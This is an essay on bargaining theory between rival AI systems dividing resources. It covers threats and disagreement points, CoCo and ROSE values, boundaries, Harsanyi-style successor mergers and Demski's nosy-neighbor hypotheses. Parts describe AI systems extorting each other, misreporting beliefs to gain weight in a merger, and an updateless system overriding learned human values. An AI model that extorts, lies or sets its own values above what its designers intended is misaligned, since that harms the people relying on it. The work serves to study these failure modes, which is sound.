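So far, both agents have received 0 whenever they failed to agree. In the steel yard, the disagreement point need not be 0, because if the talks fail, each system can seize steel, guard the steel it holds, or destroy steel that the other wants. The AI researcher Critch (2022) points out in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that behaviour during a negotiation can also change what happens after it. For example, if one party to a business deal makes an unacceptable threat, the other may call the police instead of going home.

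Suppose that A fences off a fifth of the stock, and that the rest would be ruined if the talks failed. A's no-deal utility rises from 0 to 0.2, while B's stays at 0. Nash's rule now maximises (*x* − 0.2)√(1 − *x*), which is largest when 2(1 − *x*) = *x* − 0.2. A's share rises from 0.667 to 0.733, and B's utility falls from 0.577 to 0.516. A's share also rises under the other rules, from 0.618 to 0.694 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and from 0.618 to 0.725 under the egalitarian one.

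A can do just as well by threatening B's fallback. Suppose instead that B has fenced off 4% of the stock, which is worth √0.04 = 0.2 to it, and A has fenced off nothing. Nash's rule then gives A a 0.580 share. If A acquires a torch that could burn B's reserve, B's no-deal utility drops to 0 and A's share goes back up to 0.667, without A having to light the torch.

### Why rational agents might still fight

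Fighting wastes resources, so it is not obvious why rational agents would ever do it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war. Suppose that agents A and B both value matter linearly and the winner of a fight takes the whole stock. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the stock by fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both would therefore rather accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 than fight.

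In general, if A wins with probability *p* and fighting destroys value *c*ₐ for A and *c*ᵦ for B, the acceptable splits give A between *p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ. The range is as wide as the two losses combined, so it exists whenever fighting destroys any value.

Fearon argues that a war needs further explanation even if both sides expect to gain more than they lose, contrary to what many scholars had thought. In the example, both sides expect a positive return from fighting, but their returns add up to only 0.8 of a stock worth 1. Both would do better to reach the same result without the losses from fighting. An explanation of war has to show what stopped the two sides from making that bargain beforehand.

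The prospect of a fight still affects the bargain. With the fight as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives A 0.6, the midpoint of the range. If a fight took only 0.02 from A and 0.18 from B, the range would run from 0.58 to 0.78 and A would get 0.68. The agent that fighting harms less can therefore get a larger share even if no fight happens. Risk aversion also reduces an agent's share. If B has its square-root utility again and a fight takes 0.1 from that utility, B would accept as little as 9% of the stock to avoid one, and Nash's rule gives A 0.729.

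Fearon argues that only two mechanisms fully explain why rational sides miss such a bargain. One is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose both agents value matter linearly again, but A doesn't know whether a fight would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A can make one final demand. If B's cost is 0.1, B will fight rather than let A have more than 0.7. If it is 0.3, B will let A have up to 0.9. B would therefore accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, while a demand for 0.9 gets A 0.9 if B's cost is high and a war worth 0.5 to A if it is low. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the larger demand is worth 0.74 on average, which is more than the certain 0.7, so A makes it and accepts a 40% chance of war.

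B can't prevent this by announcing that it would lose little by fighting, because it would say the same if it would lose a lot. Proof might help, but an army that shows its plans to an enemy helps the enemy prepare for them. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish on the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and Nish suggests that the Japanese army's policy of secrecy may have been responsible. Japan's British allies had a better idea of its strength.

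The other mechanism is a *commitment problem*, in which the sides can see a good bargain but at least one of them would later break it. Suppose the yard yields one unit of steel a year for four years. The winner of a war gets all the remaining steel, and each side loses 0.1 units by fighting. B would win a war this year with probability 0.4, but A is building a factory that will cut that probability to 0.1 from next year onwards.

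If B attacks now, it expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 units. If it waits, A can give it at most this year's single unit. After that, A would expect 2.6 of the remaining three units from a war, so it would never concede more than 0.4. B would get at most 1.4 units from peace, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 1.6 units over the four years, but A can't promise in the first year to keep sharing in the second, when it will be strong enough to stop.

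A large advantage to striking first can create the same problem, and so can a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. For example, a system that concedes steel may later face weapons made from it.

Fearon also considers whether the sides are fighting over something they cannot divide, but finds this explanation less convincing because they could usually take turns, draw lots or compensate the loser. Drawing lots only works if the loser accepts the result, though, which brings back the commitment problem. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the costs of peace as another possible cause, since a single fight may be cheaper than each side paying for guards indefinitely.

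DiGiovanni uses this reasoning to answer the claim that advanced AI systems would be too intelligent to fight, because fighting would leave both sides worse off. He argues that a policy can be best given what an agent knows, even if it sometimes leads to a result that everyone regrets. A's demand for 0.9 is such a policy. When it leads to war, A would have done better to ask for 0.7, but A had no way to know that.

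DiGiovanni considers a "mock fight", in which the agents skip the war and divide what they would have fought over according to each side's chance of winning. But each may suspect the other of exaggerating its chances and have no objective way to check. An agent may also bind itself to a large demand before it knows what its rival will demand, which can start a race to commit first. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he argues that the wastefulness of war doesn't guarantee peace.

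### Threats as a choice

In Fearon's model, a war has fixed odds and fixed costs, but an agent can often choose how bad a breakdown would be. The 1953 version of Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* includes this choice. Each agent first announces a threat that it must carry out if the talks fail. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the agents then bargain from there. Each agent picks its threat for the effect on the bargain, even if carrying out the threat would be foolish.

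The arithmetic is simplest if the agents can pay each other in money that both value linearly. Let *M* be the most they can earn together, and let *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ be what their threats would leave them with. Splitting the gain equally gives A

*d*ₐ + (*M* − *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ)/2.

A wants to make the difference *d*ₐ − *d*ᵦ as large as possible, and B wants to make it as small as possible. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, which has a single value if the agents can randomise. A threat that would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 7 is good for A.

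Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai based the *CoCo value* (short for "cooperative-competitive") on this calculation. Each agent gets half of *M*, and the winner of the zero-sum game also gets half of that game's value from the loser.

Suppose that A and B each get 5 from peace, and that A can instead launch an attack that leaves A with 4 and B with −2. B's only possible move is to pay A. The most they can get together is 10. Attacking puts A ahead by 6, while peace leaves them level, so A threatens to attack. The CoCo value splits the 10 equally, then adds half of A's 6-point lead to A's share and subtracts the same amount from B's, giving A 8 and B 2. B therefore pays A 3 to prevent an attack that would have left A 1 worse off than peace without the payment.

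In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous Diffractor (2022) objects that this rewards agents for inventing ways to hurt each other. If A gains an option that it doesn't care about but that B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500. In the example, a weapon that would leave B at −12 instead of −2 raises A's payoff from 8 to 13.

The CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies a certain list of axioms, so anyone who rejects it has to give up at least one of them. Diffractor blames the axiom that an agent never does worse by gaining an extra action. The proof that A must get 8 shows why:

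1. Suppose that A can only attack, and B has a button that pays (8, 2). A is 6 ahead of B in every possible outcome. The other axioms require it to stay 6 ahead in the settlement, which must therefore be (8, 2).
2. Give A the option of peace. By the disputed axiom, A still gets at least 8.
3. Take away B's button. B can't gain by losing an action, and the agents can still earn 10 together, so A still gets at least 8.

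A similar argument shows that A can't get more than 8. Diffractor accepts that B should give something up to prevent an attack if A has no choice but to attack, as it would to avert a natural disaster. But it is a mistake to conclude that B should give up just as much when A could leave it alone. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well because the other has to swerve. If that car had a steering wheel, the other driver would have a reason to ask for concessions.

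One alternative is to use a disagreement point at which neither agent could do better by changing its own move. A prefers 5 to 4, so it would not attack if the talks failed, and the settlement stays at (5, 5). Diffractor suggests a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents follow a shared random signal and neither gains by departing from it. But many games have a range of these equilibria, and the agents would disagree about which to use.

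A commenter on Diffractor's post defends the CoCo value on updateless grounds, arguing that a policy of attacking after a breakdown is good if it persuades B to pay, even though the attack itself would be a loss. The commenter would prefer the disagreement point to reflect what actually happens when talks fail, but no one can observe this if the agents always agree.

Money may be a bigger problem for two AI systems dividing a world. In the comments on Critch's post, John Wentworth notes that the CoCo value needs a resource that both agents value roughly linearly over the amounts at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that the stakes are too large for that in the most important cases, such as superintelligent systems deciding what to do with the reachable universe.

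### The ROSE value

Diffractor next proposed the *ROSE value* ("random-order surplus extraction"), which keeps the equal split but changes what the agents compete over.

A coin toss decides which agent moves first. Suppose that A wins the toss. It chooses an action on the assumption that B would respond in whatever way is best for B. A then pays B just enough to choose the response with the highest joint total instead, and keeps what remains. The amount A can extract with a given action is therefore the highest joint total available after that action, minus the most that B could get for itself. Let *E*ₐ be the largest amount A can extract in this way, and let *E*ᵦ be the same for B when it moves first. The agent that moves second pays the first to join the best overall plan and keeps the rest of *M*. Averaging over the coin toss gives A

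*M*/2 + (*E*ₐ − *E*ᵦ)/2.

This formula removes the reward for simple destruction. If A destroys 10 units of B's utility whatever B does, the joint total falls by 10, and so does the most B could get for itself. The difference between these two amounts stays the same, so A can extract no more than before.

In the example, A can extract 10 − 5 = 5 by choosing peace and 2 − (−2) = 4 by attacking, so *E*ₐ is 5. When B moves first, it has to leave A the 5 that A could get alone, so *E*ᵦ is also 5. The ROSE value is (5, 5), and B gives up nothing. The table varies the payoffs for attacking and keeps the payoffs for peace at (5, 5).

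| Payoffs if A attacks | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
| (4, −12) | (13, −3) | (5, 5) |
| (6, −2) | (9, 1) | (6, 4) |

In the last row, A actually prefers attacking to peace. B gives A the 1 unit that A would lose by holding back, but nothing for the harm that B avoids.

Diffractor proves that when only one agent can act and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only rule consistent with five axioms. The axioms require that the agents earn as much as possible together and that neither gets less than it could guarantee alone. Adding an action that duplicates existing ones must change nothing, and the acting agent must not gain by losing actions. Giving agents buttons that destroy each other's utility without reducing their own must not affect the settlement.

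The last row of the table shows how the proof works. Suppose that A can choose only between peace, at (5, 5), and a button that gives (6, 4). A can guarantee itself 6, B is sure of 4, and there are only 10 units to share, so the settlement is (6, 4). If A then gains the power to destroy utility, the settlement stays the same by the last axiom. A could now produce the attack's payoffs of (6, −2) by pressing the button and destroying 6 units of B's utility, so adding the attack as an option doesn't change the settlement either. Removing the button and the power to destroy utility then leaves the original game. A can't gain from losing these options, but it can still guarantee itself 6 by attacking, so the settlement is still (6, 4).

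The proof is less satisfying when both agents can act. Diffractor has a version for this case, but thinks its axioms aren't obvious enough. But for any number of agents with money, the ROSE value is still efficient, meaning no agent could do better without another doing worse. It also gives every agent at least what it could guarantee alone, and is unaffected by the destruction buttons.

An earlier version failed with three or more agents. Diffractor imagines a shared house with a bomb that counts as one of the agents. The bomb gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so someone has to pay it a dollar not to explode. The earlier version divided the agents into two teams and gave each agent its average contribution to a team. The bomb made almost every team worse off, so its value came out just above −1, which meant nobody paid it enough and it exploded. The final version fixes this by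 averaging over every order in which the agents might move.

The method can also be adapted to bargaining without money. At any point on the Pareto frontier, the slope gives a rate of exchange between the agents' utilities. A *ROSE point* is one where, at that rate, both agents fall equally far short of their best possible payoffs. In the matter-sharing example, the ROSE point gives A 0.556 of the stock and leaves B with a utility of 0.667. Both do better than they would by tossing a coin for the whole stock.

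Suppose A then acquires a weapon that would leave B at −5 if the talks failed. Nash's rule raises A's share from 0.667 to 0.991, but the ROSE point doesn't move. The disagreement point affects the ROSE point only if it limits how much an agent can demand. A's fenced fifth limits B's demands, so it raises A's share at the ROSE point from 0.556 to 0.644. Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, and Diffractor has not proved that every game without money has one.

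An agent can still gain from a threat that depends on what the victim does. Suppose that B can share, which gives A and B payoffs of (5, 5), or yield, which gives them (8, 2). The ROSE value is (5, 5). A then gains the option of setting a tripwire that would leave B at −10 if it shared but would do nothing if it yielded. With the tripwire set, B can get at most 2, so A can extract 8. The ROSE value becomes (6.5, 3.5). A more damaging tripwire wouldn't change this value, because A's reward depends on what it gets when B yields. This is better than rewarding A in proportion to the harm, but A still benefits from the tripwire. Diffractor later reported finding a rule that also resists such threats, though much of the work remained.

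Another objection is that the ROSE value treats refusing a favour like making a threat. Bob the baker has made a loaf, which he can give to Alice or throw away. He has no use for it, so under the ROSE value Alice needs to pay him only a cent. If the loaf is worth $3 to her, the CoCo value would have her pay $1.50. Bob could negotiate before he bakes, when the ingredients will cost him $1, but he would still get only $1.01. If Alice has an even chance of wanting bread, she could pay $2.02 when she wants it and nothing otherwise, which again just covers his costs on average.

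The objection is strong because the formula treats a baker who keeps his bread the same as a vandal who burns someone else's. Each makes another agent worse off and gains nothing directly from doing so. The price also depends on how we describe the sale. If nothing can happen without both parties' consent, the ROSE value gives the same price as the standard rules, which is $9 for an item worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer. Before applying the formula, we need to know what each side is entitled to withhold.

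### Boundaries

Critch proposes that boundaries between agents could settle this. He defines a boundary as something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a firewall or a national border. An agent with a secure boundary can walk away from a negotiation and use what it has inside, as many people can in their homes. Its payoff then doesn't depend on how the negotiation went, so that payoff can serve as a fixed disagreement point.

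Critch looks first for a strong physical barrier. If there is none, a social convention might protect a weaker barrier. If neither works, he asks whether the agents would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew what positions they would occupy. He presents this as a research idea, not a theorem.

Using boundaries to set the disagreement point would distinguish the baker's case from the vandal's. The loaf is inside Bob's shop, so he keeps it if the talks fail, and he can ask for $1.50. A can't use an attack on B to set the disagreement point, because the attack crosses B's boundary.

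The agents still have to agree on where the boundaries are. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* argues that many existing boundaries are arbitrary, including most software patents and some national borders. Other commenters add that people may claim a boundary to manipulate someone. In the steel yard, a rule that respects fences would encourage the systems to build them early. A's fence around a fifth of the stock raised its share under Nash's rule to 0.733, and a fence around half would raise it to 0.833. The rule would have to specify which fences count, or the systems would compete to enclose steel instead of threatening each other.

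Enforcement is also a difficulty. Another comment on Critch's post quotes the economist David Friedman, who explains property as a set of lines that people recognise and defend. A householder ignores a neighbour's ugly flowers but retaliates if the neighbour dumps rubbish on the lawn, and refuses to pay to prevent the dumping even if paying would cost less than going to court. Such lines could work between AI systems that recognise them and can punish anyone who crosses them, but a much stronger system may have little to fear from punishment.

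Vladimir Nesov suggests in a comment on Critch's post that a breach need not lead straight to all-out conflict. The agents might retreat to tighter, less comfortable boundaries and bargain again, then escalate further if that fails too. If so, the disagreement point for each negotiation is the expected result of the next, and the final disagreement point depends on who would win a fight.

Some agents also care about what happens inside other agents' boundaries. One commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 1* describes Steve, who sincerely believes that heretics must suffer, and Bob, whom Steve considers a heretic. No fallback is acceptable to both, even if they choose it before knowing their positions, because Steve would object on principle to any arrangement that left Bob unharmed. This is a serious problem for boundaries that depend on consent, but less so for a physical wall, which can protect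 Bob whether or not Steve approves. The paperclip system is like Steve in that it wants the steel in the staple system's casing. It might leave the casing alone because breaking in would take a lot of resources, but its values give it no other reason to.

### An environment that makes no threats

DiGiovanni distinguishes problems posed by nature from problems posed by other agents. Greater intelligence and better technology help with the first kind but are not guaranteed to help with the second, because the other agents may be improving too.

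Suppose a river will flood B's factory and cut B's payoff from 5 to −2 unless B spends 3 on a dam. B should build the dam, which leaves it with 2. B's willingness to build dams doesn't make the river more likely to flood.

If A takes the place of the river, it can attack, which gives A 4 and B −2. The harm to B and the payment needed to prevent it, 3, are the same as before. If A studies B's policy before acting, a policy of paying gives A a reason to threaten B and leaves B with 2. If B's policy is never to pay, A does better to leave B alone, because A gets 5 from peace and 4 from attacking. B then gets 5 as well. B should therefore pay to stop the river but refuse to pay A.

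This is still an agreement with the environment, because A's behaviour is a fixed function of B's policy. But A could commit to attacking unless B pays, without looking at B's policy. B would then get −2 if it refused and 2 if it paid, just as with the river. A therefore has a reason to make itself as unresponsive as a river. A real river gains nothing when B builds a dam, so B can plan for a flood without worrying that its plan will cause one.

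## Can rivals become one agent with combined values?

A would have no reason to threaten B if both systems handed the yard to a single successor. The successor would have one utility function, so it could follow the policy that is best according to its prior, as an updateless agent does, and no other agent in the yard would work against it. The two systems would first have to agree on that utility function. They might then supervise the successor's construction together, give it their steel and shut down.

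### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved the central result about combining values. He was an economist asking how a society should rank its options, but his theorem applies equally to a successor built by two machines. It has three premises:

- Each of the original agents maximises expected utility.
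- The successor also maximises expected utility.
- If every original agent likes one option at least as much as another, so does the successor. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the successor.

It follows that the successor ranks options by a weighted sum of the original utilities, *w*ₐ*U*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*U*ᵦ, with positive weights.

By the third premise, the successor must be indifferent between two options whenever A and B both are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. All three maximize expected utility, which means they value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The successor's utility must therefore be a function that turns averages of A's and B's utilities into averages of its own, and only a linear function does that. The proof assumes that all three assign the same probabilities to each option's results, an assumption that *Consistent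 Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes as implicit in the theorem.

Like the egalitarian rule, the sum depends on the units of utility. In the matter-sharing example, a successor with equal weights maximises *x* + √(1 − *x*) and gives A 0.75 of the stock, as relative utilitarianism does. If B doubles all its utilities, the successor instead maximises *x* + 2√(1 − *x*), which is largest when *x* = 0, so A gets nothing.

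Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Harsanyi did not identify the weights, and they add axioms that do. Both of their rules are forms of relative utilitarianism, with the zero at each agent's worst outcome instead of at disagreement. One rule takes the best and worst outcomes from the options available now, and the other takes them from every option that could conceivably arise. If we count only the stock in the yard, A gets 0.75. If we also count a hypothetical second yard of the same size, A's best possible utility doubles to 2, while B's rises only to √2. Dividing each agent's utility by its new maximum reduces A's share of the existing stock to 0.5.

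The systems would still have to choose weights even if they allowed a few exceptions to the third premise. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a successor violates the premise only slightly, it still ranks options by something close to a weighted sum.

They can, however, agree on a bargain first and then find the weights that produce it. If lotteries are available, every outcome on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. To reach Nash's solution, which gives A two-thirds of the stock, they would weight B's utility 1.15 times as heavily as A's. This doesn't work as well if both systems' utilities are linear in the amount of matter they get, because a weighted sum then either scores every division equally or is highest when one system gets everything. The successor could carry out an equal split without having any preference for it,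 so the systems would have to write the split into its instructions.

### When the rivals predict different things

Harsanyi's theorem fails if the rivals disagree about how the world works. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

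Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, whereas an equal split would give each of them 20. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can't do this. If Alice's weight is between one-third and two-thirds of the total, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is lower, Bob does. Even when the weights produce a tie and the robot breaks it by colour, one of them expects no more than 20.

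The solution is to change the weights as evidence comes in. Before the robot sees anything, Alice and Bob want it to have a policy that maximises a weighted sum of what each of them expects by their own beliefs. That sum has a separate term for each possible observation *o*, so the robot can maximise each term on its own. When it sees *o*, it should maximise

*w*₁ · P₁(*o*) · E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂ · P₂(*o*) · E₂[*U*₂],

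where P₁(*o*) is the probability that Alice gave to the observation and E₁[*U*₁] is her expected utility by her own beliefs, given what the robot has seen. The subscript 2 marks the same quantities for Bob. Each side's weight is thus multiplied by the probability it gave to what the robot observed. If the two always agree on the probabilities, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

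Suppose A and B disagree about whether it will rain on the day their successor divides the steel. A thinks the probability is 0.9 and B thinks it is 0.3. They start with equal weights. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If it stays dry, A's rescaled weight is 0.125 and B's is 0.875.

With these weights, the successor gives A 97% of the stock if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. By its own beliefs, A expects a utility of 0.875, up from 0.75 under fixed equal weights, and B expects 0.75, up from 0.5. Both prefer this arrangement, although rain doesn't affect what either can do with steel.

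Small differences in accuracy can shift the weights a lot over time. If one side gives a probability of 0.9 to each of ten observations and the other gives 0.8, the first side's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.76.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare the process to a bet on whether the singer Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer would not affect any other decision Alice or Bob faces, but it matters to anyone who has bet on it. A policy is not yet Pareto optimal if it could still settle a bet both sides would like to make.

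Peitler and Schlag cite an earlier impossibility result by Philippe Mongin. When members of a society differ in both tastes and beliefs, the society's preferences generally can't both respect the members' unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility under a single set of beliefs. Critch's successor gets around this and remains a single agent only because the systems build their bet into its picture of the world. It acts as though a hidden coin had decided which of two worlds it is in. In one, A's beliefs are true and A's utility function is the right one to maximise, and in the other the same holds for B. Evidence about rain then counts as evidence about whose values are correct. Critch calls the coin a fiction and notes that many people would consider this mixing of facts and values a mistake.

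### The frozen lake experiment

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) proved the same result and tested an agent built on it. The agent moved around FrozenLake, a small grid with two goals. One side wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong square. The agent could always see its position. The researchers computed its policy in advance and ran it in each kind of world.

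In the world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move slightly favoured the first side's beliefs, since that side had given it a probability of 1 and the other had given it 0.8. After eight successful moves, the first side's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the other's, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the agent slipped on its first move. The first side had given slipping a probability of zero, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

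The second run shows that a side loses all its weight if it gave zero probability to something the successor then observes. No later observation can restore that weight, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Before joining such a merger, a system should give at least a small probability to everything the successor might observe.

Desai and colleagues examined whether the losing side might want to end the arrangement. At each step, they ran 100 simulations in the world the losing side believed in and recorded how much future reward that side would expect. In the world without slipping, the side that wanted goal 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned away, and then its expectations fell sharply. In the slippery world, the other side lost hope after one move. The experiment confirms that the agent settles bets as the theorem requires, but neither side could leave, so it doesn't show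 whether a losing side would stay. The paper's reviewers asked for more tests in richer environments. One of them doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

### Who sets the weights, and who keeps to them?

Maximising A's utility and ignoring B is Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Critch acknowledges this and lists the starting weights among the remaining problems. Neither side will accept weights that leave it below its disagreement point. Within that limit, choosing the weights means choosing a point on the frontier, which is the bargaining problem A and B had before they considered merging.

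One proposal is to base the weights on power. *Gains from trade*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a galaxy-spanning republic negotiating with a slug that may own one leaf. The post scores each side at 0 if they don't trade and at 1 if it fully controls the other's decisions. The leaf is all the republic could gain, so it adds a full point to the republic's score, while each star adds almost nothing to the slug's because the slug could gain a galaxy. The republic therefore dominates when the successor adds up the scores. If the scores instead ran from 0 at each side's worst possible outcome to 1 at its best, the slug would receive a large part of the galaxy's production.

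This rule is unstable between near equals. A commenter on the post gives the example of Alice, who owns 1.01 units of resources, and Carol, who owns 1, where both value resources linearly. Alice has slightly less to gain from Carol than Carol has from her, so the rule gives slightly more weight to each unit Alice receives, and she gets everything. Another commenter adds that Alice would then refuse a gift of 1 unit for herself and 1.02 for Carol. The gift would benefit both of them before the merger, but it would make Carol richer than Alice, so Carol would get everything. The post's defence of this risk is that an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet should gain on average, but that is a weak defence for A and B, who already know each other.

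The sides may also lie about their beliefs. The shifting weights don't always discourage this, although a reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* thought they would, because a side that predicts badly loses influence. In the rain example, A already gets nothing on a dry day, so it loses nothing by claiming to be certain of rain. If B reports its belief honestly, this lie raises A's expected utility slightly, from 0.875 to 0.880. Critch warns that a side may also exaggerate what it could get without a deal to obtain a higher starting weight.

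He assumes the two sides know each other's beliefs and have already taken them into account. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should learn from his opinion instead of betting against it, and she might give up some of her weight in return for his information.

The systems also have to keep to the terms after one of them loses the bet. Suppose A has a fence around a fifth of the stock, which it would keep if the merger collapsed. On a dry day, the successor gives A nothing, so A would do better to leave and take its fifth, even though it thought the bet was good the day before. An updateless agent would accept the loss, but an agent that updates will accept it only if the successor can stop it from leaving or the agent has already shut down.

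The successor could instead guarantee A a fifth of the stock whatever the weather. A would then expect 0.895 from the bet and B 0.676. B would do worse than under the original bet, but both would do better than with fixed equal weights. Such a guarantee reduces the need for enforcement because neither side ends up with less than it could get by leaving. However, it protects A only while the fence is secure, and the successor may be able to take the fence too.

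Even if both sides respect a merger, the successor agent may still meet rivals that copy or simulate it. Critch warns that two parties who don't understand how an agent should reason in such cases might give their successor a policy that leaves it open to extortion.

### Agreements made under uncertainty

A and B bet on the rain because they disagree about the odds. Some agreements benefit both sides even when the two sides agree about the odds, as long as neither knows the result yet. House insurance works this way, since nobody will insure a house against lightning that has already struck it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to agreements that countries or individuals might make before AI-driven progress reshapes the distribution of wealth and power.

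In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1. Each country's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, which is the utility of a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each country 5,000. Giving each country the 100 units that would make it indifferent to the gamble would leave 9,800.

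This surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an equal split to the gamble unless one has more than about a 92% chance of winning. If one country is certain to win, no deal can benefit both.

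Forethought argues that the two countries should therefore agree early. Suppose the odds are even now and news next year will make one country a 90% favourite. Neither knows which country it will be, but the news will reduce the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016 either way. Forethought proves that waiting for news can't increase the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. A favourite may still want to wait if it expects a fixed fraction of the surplus, because its bargaining position may improve. The weaker country can offer it a larger fraction to sign now.

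The numbers depend heavily on both countries valuing resources logarithmically. If they valued resources linearly, each would expect 5,000.5 units from the contest and only 5,000 from an equal split, so neither would gain by agreeing. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible may be in this position. It could still have a reason to make a deal if the contest destroyed resources, but uncertainty about the winner alone wouldn't give it one.

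Different attitudes to risk can also make a deal possible. Forethought describes Annie and Bob, who will each have 100 units if the economy grows enormously and 10 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. Annie values resources linearly, while Bob's utility is logarithmic. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the economy grows, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it doesn't. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66 units. Bob's prospects become worth as much to him as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

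Two parties can also make trades that depend on which moral theory is correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some theory is correct, and that Ava thinks resources would then do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each starts with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040, while Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units. The trade requires a judge whom both trust to decide whether the theory is correct, and Forethought suggests that a future AI system might fill that role.

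The commitment problem makes enforcement hardest between great powers, since sanctions may not deter a country that has become strong enough to take everything. Forethought considers several remedies. The countries could expand at the same pace so that neither gains a decisive lead, give AI systems the power to punish violations, or jointly build an independent force to enforce the treaty. That force would resemble the successor that A and B might build, but with a narrower task. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but acknowledges that a country might secretly develop a decisive technology.

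The main drawback is that people would make enormous decisions before they understood them. Giving away a share of the future without grasping its value is a mistake from the start, unlike losing a fair bet. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting a later adjudicator cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. It concedes that these safeguards would also block some good deals.

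A merger makes this problem worse because it fixes both sides' utility functions in the successor, whereas a treaty over resources leaves each side free to change its mind about how to use its share. The sides also have the strongest reason to agree when they know least. A cancellation clause helps only if someone can still enforce it against the successor.

### Bargaining between hypotheses inside one agent

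Bargaining theory can also apply within a single agent. An agent uncertain about its values has several hypotheses about what it should want, and it may neglect some of them if it is updateless. Abram Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation.

Demski imagines that the designers of a superintelligent system have narrowed human values down to two equally likely possibilities, puppies or rainbows. The system will learn which is right within seconds of starting up. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose first that each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. Then always making rainbows is worth 50 on average, always making puppies is worth 45, and making whichever one humans value is worth 95. An updateless system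 therefore makes whichever one humans value, as its designers hoped.

Now suppose that each hypothesis assigns its own good the same value in both worlds. The puppy hypothesis, for example, also assigns value to the puppies that the system would have made if the rainbow hypothesis had been right. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". A system could care about a world that doesn't exist by caring about a detailed simulation of it or about mathematical facts that describe it.

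Always making rainbows is now worth 200 by the rainbow hypothesis and nothing by the puppy hypothesis, for an average of 100. Making whichever good humans value in each world is worth 100 by the first hypothesis and 90 by the second, for an average of 95. An updateless system therefore always makes rainbows, even after it learns that humans value puppies.

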